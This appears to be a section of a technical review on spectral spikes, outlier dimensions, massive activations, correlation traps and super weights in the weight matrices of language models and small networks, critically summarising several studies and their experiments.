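The trained matrices have 12 to 28 times as many large weights as Gaussian matrices of the same size. Individual weights may have a heavy-tailed distribution, but differences in scale between rows or columns could also explain the excess. Rows or columns with a larger scale contribute most of the large weights, even when the weights within each row or column are Gaussian.

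Almost none of these weights are likely to produce a spike alone. In a query matrix, a single entry has to reach 64σ to do so, which is 16 times the cutoff. Weights of 4σ can produce a spike together, but this takes 256 of them in one column, and the average column of a query matrix in LLaMA-3-8B has about seven. The survey doesn't report the size of the largest weights, so a few could exceed 64σ.

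The removal results suggest that large weights in the key matrices matter most, since zeroing them did more damage than zeroing nearly four times as many large weights in the query matrices. But no control zeroed the same number of ordinary weights. The large weights also include those in outlier dimensions, so the damage could come from losing structure that spans whole columns rather than a few crucial entries.

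A separate table in the paper gives much lower counts of large weights, such as 48,599 for the query matrices of LLaMA-2-7B. These appear to be counts of outlying singular values, entered by mistake. The query matrices have an average of 1,518.7 outlying singular values each, which gives 48,598 across the 32 layers. The other entries match in the same way, so the paper's conclusions about how large weights are divided among the four types of matrix are unreliable.

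### Singular vectors that peak at outlier dimensions

*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on the vectors. It examines the last layer of eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It defines an outlier dimension as a coordinate whose activation is among the largest 1 percent of all activations in the layer for at least half of 50,000 text fragments. Massive activations, by contrast, occur only at certain tokens.

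In Pythia-12b, 36 of the 5,120 residual-stream coordinates are unusually large. To find out why, Macocco and colleagues took the singular value decomposition of the last down-projection matrix and examined its left singular vectors, which have one entry per residual-stream coordinate. They marked the peaks in each vector, meaning entries more than three standard deviations from the vector's mean.

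The first singular vector had 7 peaks, 4 of them at outlier dimensions, and the second had 43 peaks, 25 of them at outlier dimensions. If the peaks fell at random, about 0.05 and 0.3 matches would be expected. The other models had similar overlaps, so the strongest output directions of the last MLP peak at outlier dimensions more often than chance would predict.

The number of peaks does not measure localization, however. A random vector of this length would have about 14 coordinates beyond three standard deviations, twice as many as the first singular vector. The singular vector may have fewer because a few very large coordinates hold much of its squared mass, leaving less for the others. The IPR or the largest squared coordinate would settle this, but the paper reports neither. It also omits the right singular vectors, which would show whether a peak comes from a large row or from a single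 weight to one neuron.

The final LayerNorm also contributes to these outliers. In Pythia-12b, 16 of the 52 peaks in its gains are at outlier dimensions, as are 20 of the 39 peaks in its biases, the constants it adds to each coordinate. In one of the eight models, StableLM-12b, the gains seem to matter most. Testing only the down matrix would miss the gains' contribution, because they act after it.

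These coordinates have a function in most of the models. Setting the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12b to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0 to 34.3 percent, while zeroing 36 random coordinates changed it by at most 0.1 points. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions, the model predicted "the" for almost a third of the texts. The outlier dimensions give common words a constant advantage, which the other coordinates have to outweigh when a rarer word fits better. In OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, removing the outlier dimensions hardly changed accuracy.

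A singular vector that peaks at these coordinates can therefore reflect something useful the model learned, like the industry vectors in the stock market data. The coordinates change during training, though. Pythia-12b had 38 outlier dimensions after 4,000 training steps, but only 11 of these were among the final 36.

### Massive activations and the leading direction of a layer

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) report in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* that massive activations also line up with a singular vector. They found that all tokens with massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B point in nearly the same direction, regardless of the text or the layer, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between pairs.

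To predict this direction from the weights, Wang and colleagues replaced each layer with a single matrix. For the attention part, they multiplied the RMSNorm gains, the value matrix and the output matrix, which is how attention acts on a token that can only attend to itself. For the MLP, they replaced the nonlinear step with the linear function that fits it best. If A and F are the resulting matrices, the whole layer is approximately

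L = I + A + F + FA.

The identity matrix I is there because each layer adds its result to the residual stream.

They then compared the top left singular vector of L with the direction of the massive activations. The angle was 6.05 degrees in layer 2, where the massive activations appear, and 2.93 degrees in layer 31, which removes them. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular. The angles were large in the layers in between, which barely change the massive activations.

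These results imply that the top left vector in layer 2 is strongly localized, although Wang and colleagues did not compute its IPR. An and colleagues had traced the massive activations to coordinates 1415 and 2533. After this layer's MLP, the vector for the first token of a text has an average length of 932, compared with about 47 for an ordinary token. If the rest of the first token's vector is about as large as an ordinary token's vector, these two coordinates hold over 99 percent of its squared length. A singular vector within 6.05 degrees of the first token's vector then has an IPR of at least about 0.47, more than 600 times the random level.

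This still doesn't identify a single weight. The matrix L maps the residual stream to itself, so its left and right singular vectors are both indexed by residual coordinates, not neurons. A localized left vector could come from one extreme weight in the down matrix, a large row, or several neurons that write to the same two coordinates. Distinguishing these cases requires decomposing the down matrix itself.

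The right singular vectors show what triggers a massive activation. Wang and colleagues fed each right singular vector of the MLP matrix F in layer 2 into the actual MLP, and only the top one produced a very large output. The first token of a text has a large component along this vector (a coefficient of about 1.5), but the same token in second position usually has a much smaller one. When they removed this component from the MLP's input, the massive activations disappeared, but the model produced random text.

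The direction is also nearly the same in LLaMA-2-7B and in versions of it trained further for conversation and programming, but almost perpendicular to the direction in LLaMA-3-8B. Wang and colleagues suggest using it to recognize models derived from one another. Anyone could defeat this test by rotating the residual stream, which would change the direction without changing the model's output.

Outlier dimensions in the weights don't always come with such activations. Dewage and colleagues found 11 persistent dimensions in both BERT and RoBERTa, but Wang and colleagues found no tokens of unusually large norm in either model.

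### No survey has run the full test on a language model

The table compares which vectors each study examined and how.

| Study | Models | Singular vectors examined | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thamm and colleagues | Image classifiers | Shorter side of each matrix | IPR and Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, averaged over 15 vectors |
| Staats and colleagues | BERT, Llama-3.1-8B | Right | Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, averaged over 15 vectors; overlap with activations (BERT only) |
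| Dewage and colleagues | 11 transformers | None | Singular values, row and column norms, large weights |
| Macocco and colleagues | 8 language models | Left, last down matrix only | Peaks beyond three standard deviations |
| Wang and colleagues | Many language models | Left and right, for whole layers or MLPs | Angle to massive activations, effect on token norms |

None of these studies computed the IPR of both singular vectors for individual spikes in a language model's weight matrices, and none combined that measurement with the deletion and shuffle checks. They give good evidence that some residual coordinates have unusually large rows and columns, and that some leading singular vectors are weighted toward the coordinates with the largest activations. It is still unknown how many spikes in a large language model come from a single weight.

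The missing survey would need little computing power. LLaMA-2-7B has 224 attention and MLP matrices, and an ordinary workstation can decompose each in minutes.

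## Experiments that train networks past overfitting or remove single weights

The surveys describe finished models, so they can't show when a spike appeared or how the model would behave without it. Experiments can address both questions. Some researchers have trained small networks far longer than usual and tracked the spectra of their weights. Others have deleted single weights from language models and measured how much worse the models performed.

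### Three networks trained past their best point

Some networks fit their training data early, do badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly improve on it. Researchers call this grokking. Prakash and Martin kept training three such networks long after the improvement. Test accuracy eventually fell while training accuracy stayed near perfect, a phase they call anti-grokking.

One network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. It had 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 200 neurons and ten outputs, and it trained on only 1,000 images for ten million steps. Another was a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo a fixed number. The last, an eight-layer model in the style of GPT-2, learned invented facts about 2,000 entities. It was tested on combining two known facts to infer one it hadn't seen, much as two facts about parents can identify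 someone's grandmother.

Prakash and Martin ran the shuffle check on each weight matrix at saved points during training and counted the correlation traps. The table gives the average counts.

| Matrix | Before test accuracy improves | At the best test accuracy | After long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 ± 5.6 |
| MNIST, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 ± 0 |
| MNIST with weight decay, first layer | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
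| MNIST with weight decay, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Modular addition, average of eight matrices | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

In modular addition, average test accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.97 and then fell to 0.68 as the traps appeared. By then all eight matrices had traps, ranging from three in the query and value matrices to seven in the embedding. In the GPT-2-style model, traps appeared around when the test loss was lowest.

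It is less clear whether traps appear before test accuracy declines or at the same time. The table in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, the first report on the MNIST experiment, lists one trap in each hidden layer at the best test accuracy, although according to its text none appeared until the decline. The two later reports list zero traps at that point. In all three reports, a network that has only memorized its training data has no traps, so traps distinguish the late decline from early memorization, even though both combine perfect training accuracy with poor test accuracy.

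Weight decay reduced both the number of traps and the drop in accuracy in the MNIST network. But weight decay restrains all the weights at once, so this doesn't show that the traps caused the drop. The GPT-2-style model was also trained with weight decay, at a tenth of the strength, and its performance still declined.

Prakash and Martin also wanted to rule out that traps simply reflect larger weights overall. They changed the scale of the weights in the MNIST checkpoints and found the same pattern of counts. But the total weight norm in these checkpoints also rose mainly during the decline, from 16.8 to 27.6, so the experiment doesn't clearly separate the number of traps from the overall size of the weights. A simpler argument separates them. Multiplying every weight in a matrix by the same number scales the singular values and the fitted edge by the same factor, so the number of traps doesn't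 change.

The same experiment found an average of 5.5 traps in the MNIST network's output layer, a 10 by 200 matrix with only ten singular values. The Marchenko-Pastur law applies to large matrices, so a count that places more than half of this layer's spectrum outside the bulk means little. The counts for the first layer, which has 200 singular values, are more trustworthy.

The two earlier reports also measured the exponent of a power law fitted to the largest eigenvalues of the unshuffled matrix. This exponent describes the spectrum, unlike the tail exponent μ, which describes the entries. According to *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, it fell from 5.0 to 0.9 in the first layer of the MNIST network over the three phases. In the embedding of the modular addition network, it rose from about 2 to 3.1 during the decline. The number of traps rose in both networks, so it is the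 more consistent sign of this kind of overfitting.

### Several large weights more often than one

Prakash and Martin found that traps often localize, but usually because of several large or moderately large weights rather than a single extraordinary one. They don't report inverse participation ratios (IPRs), but some of the extreme weights in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* allow a rough check of this claim.

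In the first layer of an overfitted MNIST network, the extreme weights included −14.78 and 5.67. The experiment multiplied the standard random starting weights by 8, giving this layer an initial standard deviation of about 0.165. If most weights kept that spread, the detachment threshold for the 200 by 784 matrix is 3.3 and the edge of the noise bulk is 6.9. Both weights exceed the threshold in magnitude, so each could produce a trap alone. The −14.78 weight would hold about 97 percent of the left singular vector's squared mass and 91 percent of the right singular vector's.

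In the second layer, by contrast, the most extreme reported weight is −4.68, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 4.62. A single entry of that size would produce a singular value less than 0.001 above the edge, too little to detect, yet the experiments consistently found a trap in this layer. Other weights must contribute, unless the bulk of the weights had shrunk a lot during training.

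A trap can have several sources only if large entries share a row or column, which can happen by chance when the matrix is shuffled. If 20 large entries are scattered over a 200 by 784 matrix, on average about one pair shares a row or column. In a 200 by 200 matrix, about two pairs do.

A trap that depends on such a pair should appear in some shuffles but not others, while an entry well above the threshold should produce a trap every time. Prakash and Martin repeated the shuffles and found that the number of traps varied slightly but stayed clearly above zero. This fits a mixture of both kinds of trap, although they give no figures for the variation.

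The first layer's shuffled spectrum also suggests that many weights had grown. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* reports a largest gap of 0.30 between the cumulative distributions of this spectrum and the fitted Marchenko-Pastur law, in a matrix with nine traps. Nine eigenvalues out of 200 can account for a gap of at most 0.045, so the rest of the spectrum must also have departed from the law, which one or two huge weights would not cause. This mismatch also makes the fitted edge, and therefore the exact number of traps, less certain.

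Traps can also be spread out, most likely because of a shift in the average weight. In the first MNIST layer, a shift of about 5 percent of a standard deviation would reach the threshold. The two earlier reports describe traps as large shifts in the average. One extreme weight can't cause such a shift, since −14.78 divided among 156,800 entries changes the average by only about 0.0001. Subtracting the average before the shuffle would show which traps come from such a shift, but none of the reports describes this test.

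### Vectors of the shuffled matrix and of the trained matrix

Prakash and Martin examined the localization of the shuffled matrix's singular vectors. If such a vector concentrates on row 12, a large weight has landed in row 12, but it may have come from any neuron. We can tell which neuron only by tracing the weight back to its original position.

When a trap comes from a single dominant weight, tracing that weight back usually leads to a matching spike in the trained matrix. A trap with several sources may have no matching spike, because two weights that the shuffle put in the same row may come from unrelated neurons. Conversely, a spike caused by a large row in the trained matrix leaves no trap. Measuring the IPR of traps therefore can't replace measuring the IPR of the trained matrix's spikes.

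*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* shows the top right singular vector of the first MNIST layer as an image, since the vector has one coordinate per pixel. The image looks like noise early in training, is a smooth ring when test accuracy peaks, and resembles a handwritten 8 after accuracy declines. The rows of several neurons also come to look like digits.

The paper calls these patterns localized, but each spreads over a digit's strokes, which cover on the order of a hundred pixels. A pattern localized on a single weight would appear as one bright pixel. In the decision table, a digit pattern is closer to a large row, or a small group of large rows, than to a single large entry. Shuffling would scatter a digit-shaped row, so the digit pattern itself can't produce the traps. The extreme weights may sit inside these rows, which would connect the two observations, but the paper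 doesn't give their positions.

### Replacing a trap with a random vector

Localization turned out to be a poor guide to whether a trap matters. Prakash and Martin report that it gave only a limited signal, and that the relationship changed from one experiment to another. Their theory suggests why. The variance that one spectral direction v, with eigenvalue λ, adds to some measured quantity is

λ (b·v)²,

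where b describes how sensitive the quantity is to each coordinate. The direction matters if λ is large and v overlaps with b. Whether v is concentrated on three coordinates or spread over three hundred doesn't enter the formula separately.

They therefore tested the traps directly:

1. Map the trap back to the original layer and replace it with a suitable random vector.
2. Feed random inputs to the original network and the altered one. These are random tokens for the transformers and Gaussian noise for the MNIST network.
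3. Measure how far the two sets of output probabilities differ, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical.

Within each network, replacing traps with scores near zero had little effect on test accuracy, and replacing traps with higher scores had more. The scores depend on the model, so a value from one network can't serve as a cutoff for another. For the GPT-2-style model, the experiments covered only one layer at one checkpoint.

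The test needs no data from the original task, but it shows only how much the network uses a trap. Prakash and Martin label a trap harmful if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction. For most traps, replacing them lowered test accuracy further or made little difference, and it only sometimes improved accuracy slightly. Many of the "harmful" traps are therefore weights that the overfitted network depends on, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which traps cause the decline in accuracy and removing them reverses it.

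In one case, a trap did distort the network's behaviour. When Prakash and Martin shuffled the pixels of each test image, the overfitted MNIST network assigned most images to a few digits, especially 5. It also answered 5 almost every time when given Gaussian noise with the same average and variance as real images. Replacing one trap direction in the first layer greatly reduced the network's bias towards 5 on real images. Prakash and Martin conclude that the network had come to rely on the overall brightness of an image instead of its shape. They show the noise tests only for the overfitted network, so it may already have favoured one digit when given noise before its accuracy fell.

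Removed traps usually came back when training continued, so a single deletion doesn't remove their cause, which is still present in the data, the loss and the optimizer.

### Traps in large open models

Prakash and Martin also counted traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI. They found many and suggest that such models may have overfitted their training data in harmful ways, but say that the counts are screening evidence and don't establish harm. They didn't run the replacement test on these models, and there is no sequence of checkpoints in which to look for a decline.

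A large language model can have traps for reasons other than overfitting. Any weight well above the detachment threshold still produces a spike after shuffling, and language models depend on some very large weights. A high trap count in gpt-oss could therefore come from overfitting, useful large weights or a nonzero average weight. Tracing the traps to individual entries would narrow down the cause.

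In the experiments, traps appeared when three small networks lost accuracy after very long training. Replacing the traps hurt more often than it helped, and several weights usually contributed to a trap. These results support a weaker claim than the one in Martin (2026). *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* describes traps as isolated rank-one changes to the weights that distort the spectrum and induce overfitting.

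Martin also wrote WeightWatcher, the software that counts the traps, and no independent group appears to have replicated the results. A replication would require few resources, because the MNIST run took about 11 hours on one workstation graphics card and the code is public. It would be most useful if it fitted the edge with a different method, since the counts depend on that step.

### Removing super weights

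Like the research on super weights, the deletion check starts by setting a weight to zero, but it then measures the effect on the spectrum rather than on the model's performance.

Yu and colleagues discovered super weights by looking for extreme activations during a single run of a model, which left open whether other texts would reveal the same weights. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.28 billion parameters, and recorded which positions in the down matrices caused the largest activation peaks. Only 58 different positions appeared. Nine of them appeared in all 1,000 samples, so those nine are a property of the trained network and not of the text. They lie in layers 1 to 12 of the model's 16. The next most frequent position appeared in 63 percent of the samples.

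The removal experiment used a different set of weights, whose coordinates Yu and colleagues had published. Removing the two listed for OLMo-1B multiplied perplexity by 3,663. The table compares this with results for other models, including some in which Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights instead. ARC-Easy is a set of four-choice school science questions, so guessing gives about 25 percent accuracy.

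| Model | Weights removed | How chosen | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | Activation peaks | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | Activation peaks | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | Activation peaks | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | Activation peaks | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | Activation peaks | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
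| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Size | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | Size | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |

Subramanian and colleagues removed weights chosen by size from three more models and again saw no effect. They conclude that super weights don't occur in all language models, but the experiment can't show this. They used only one selection method per model, so Qwen2.5-1.5B may have super weights that are not its largest weights. Its largest weights reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, but removing them had no effect.

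Neither group measured whether these weights produce spikes. A down matrix in OLMo-1B is 2,048 by 8,192, so a single entry has to exceed 64σ to produce one. A weight of 0.83 exceeds this if σ is below 0.013, but Subramanian and colleagues don't report σ. If ordinary weights have a similar spread in the two models, the Qwen weight is the better candidate for a single-entry spike, although removing it changed nothing.

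Tracing a spike to one weight doesn't show whether the model needs that weight, since some single large weights are indispensable and others do nothing. Similarly, how localized the traps were gave little indication of whether replacing them would matter. To find both a spike's source and its function, one has to run the deletion check and also measure the model's performance after the deletion.

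A function that depends on one weight can instead be spread over many. A forum post, *Superweight Surgery*, describes deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small correction to a single row of the matrix. The correction recovered about 93 percent of the lost performance without restoring the original weight. It was spread over the row, in a direction perpendicular to the original. If the original weight produced a spike, the localization test would classify it as a single large entry, whereas it would classify the replacement as a large row. This evidence comes from one experiment on one model.

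### Training only the largest weights

If a few weights matter so much, training only those weights might be an efficient way to adapt a model. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on OLMo-1B, which scored 60.65 percent on ARC-Easy before this training.

| What they trained | Number of trained parameters | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 largest weights | 100 | 25.3% |
| 4,096 largest weights | 4,096 | 26.3% |
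| The same weights and their immediate neighbours | about 36,900 | 25.6% |
| Random weights in the down matrices | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| Low-rank change to the down matrices | 1.31 million | 68.8% |
| Low-rank change to the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.9% |

Training the largest weights reduced the model to chance performance, while training the same number of randomly chosen weights improved it. The small number of trained weights therefore doesn't explain the failure. The random control was run only once, but ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap of 38 percentage points.

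Subramanian and colleagues call all these positions super weights, but Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so most of the positions are simply large weights. This makes the result more relevant to spikes than the name suggests.

They explain the failure by a feedback loop, in which a large weight causes a large activation, a large gradient and then a large update. This is doubtful because they used AdamW, which rescales gradients as Adam does, so a large gradient doesn't by itself lead to a large update. A simpler possibility is that updates of similar size do more damage at these positions. If a weight multiplies a huge activation, changing that weight by 0.01 alters the output far more than the same change to an ordinary weight would.

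The low-rank changes in the table come from LoRA, a common method that adds a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. Every entry can change, but only in a few shared patterns. Subramanian and colleagues tested whether such a change has its own indispensable entries. They located the 1,000 largest entries of a trained change, then froze the rows and columns containing those positions in fresh training runs. Accuracy averaged 62.8 percent, compared with 62.7 percent without freezing. They conclude that no single position in the change is critical. But a fresh run can compensate through the other positions as it trains, so this isn't comparable to deleting a super weight from a finished model. A comparable test would set the largest entries of a trained change to zero.

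### How the rows behind massive activations grow

McClendon and colleagues followed massive activations through training. For the largest coordinates of the residual stream, they also recorded the combined norm of the weight rows that write to them.

In their model with 51 million parameters, this norm first grew in proportion to the square root of training time. Weight decay limited how far the activation rose. When they continued training with different amounts of decay, the peak activation was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay coefficient, so four times as much decay about halved the peak. Without decay, the activation did not peak during the observed training.

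A simple balance produces both results. Let m be the size of the activation and suppose that it is proportional to the norm of the writer rows. If the optimizer's push weakens as 1/m and weight decay pulls back in proportion to m, then

rate of growth of m = c/m − λm,

where λ is the decay coefficient and c is a constant. While m is small, the first term dominates and m grows as the square root of time. Growth stops when the two terms are equal, at m = √(c/λ). McClendon and colleagues inferred the 1/m push from the heights of the peaks, so the square-root growth they measured is a separate check on it.

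After the peak, the activation shrank by about a fifth even though the norm of the writer rows grew by 6 percent, from 10.8 to 11.5. The activation per unit of norm fell from 4.2 to 3.2, and McClendon and colleagues did not find out why. A shrinking massive activation is therefore no evidence that the corresponding large row, or any spike it produces, is shrinking too.

The large coordinates emerge early in training. In Pythia-410m, the three that end up largest were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000. From step 16,000 to the end, their share of the squared length of the vector for the token that carries the massive activations rose from 55 to 99 percent, mostly because the other large coordinates shrank. Many attention heads direct much of their attention to this token. At step 16,000, removing one of the three coordinates reduced this attention by at most 0.015, but removing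 all three reduced it by 0.08, so the three could still partly replace one another.

Continued training also tends to restore these activations, as it does the traps in the MNIST network. When McClendon and colleagues set the writer rows of the largest coordinate to zero in the 51-million-parameter model, training rebuilt the activation. When they doubled the rows during the later decline, 300 more steps removed 73 percent of the resulting increase in the size of the token's vector. When they instead enlarged the top 16 coordinates together to produce the same increase, training removed 71 percent of it. Training therefore seems to regulate the size of the whole vector more than any particular coordinate.

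All these measurements are of whole rows, combined across layers, so they don't show whether the norm grows because thousands of weights increase slightly or because one weight becomes enormous. Only in the second case would a single large entry account for a large row. Recording the largest weight's share of each row's squared norm at the saved checkpoints would show which happens.
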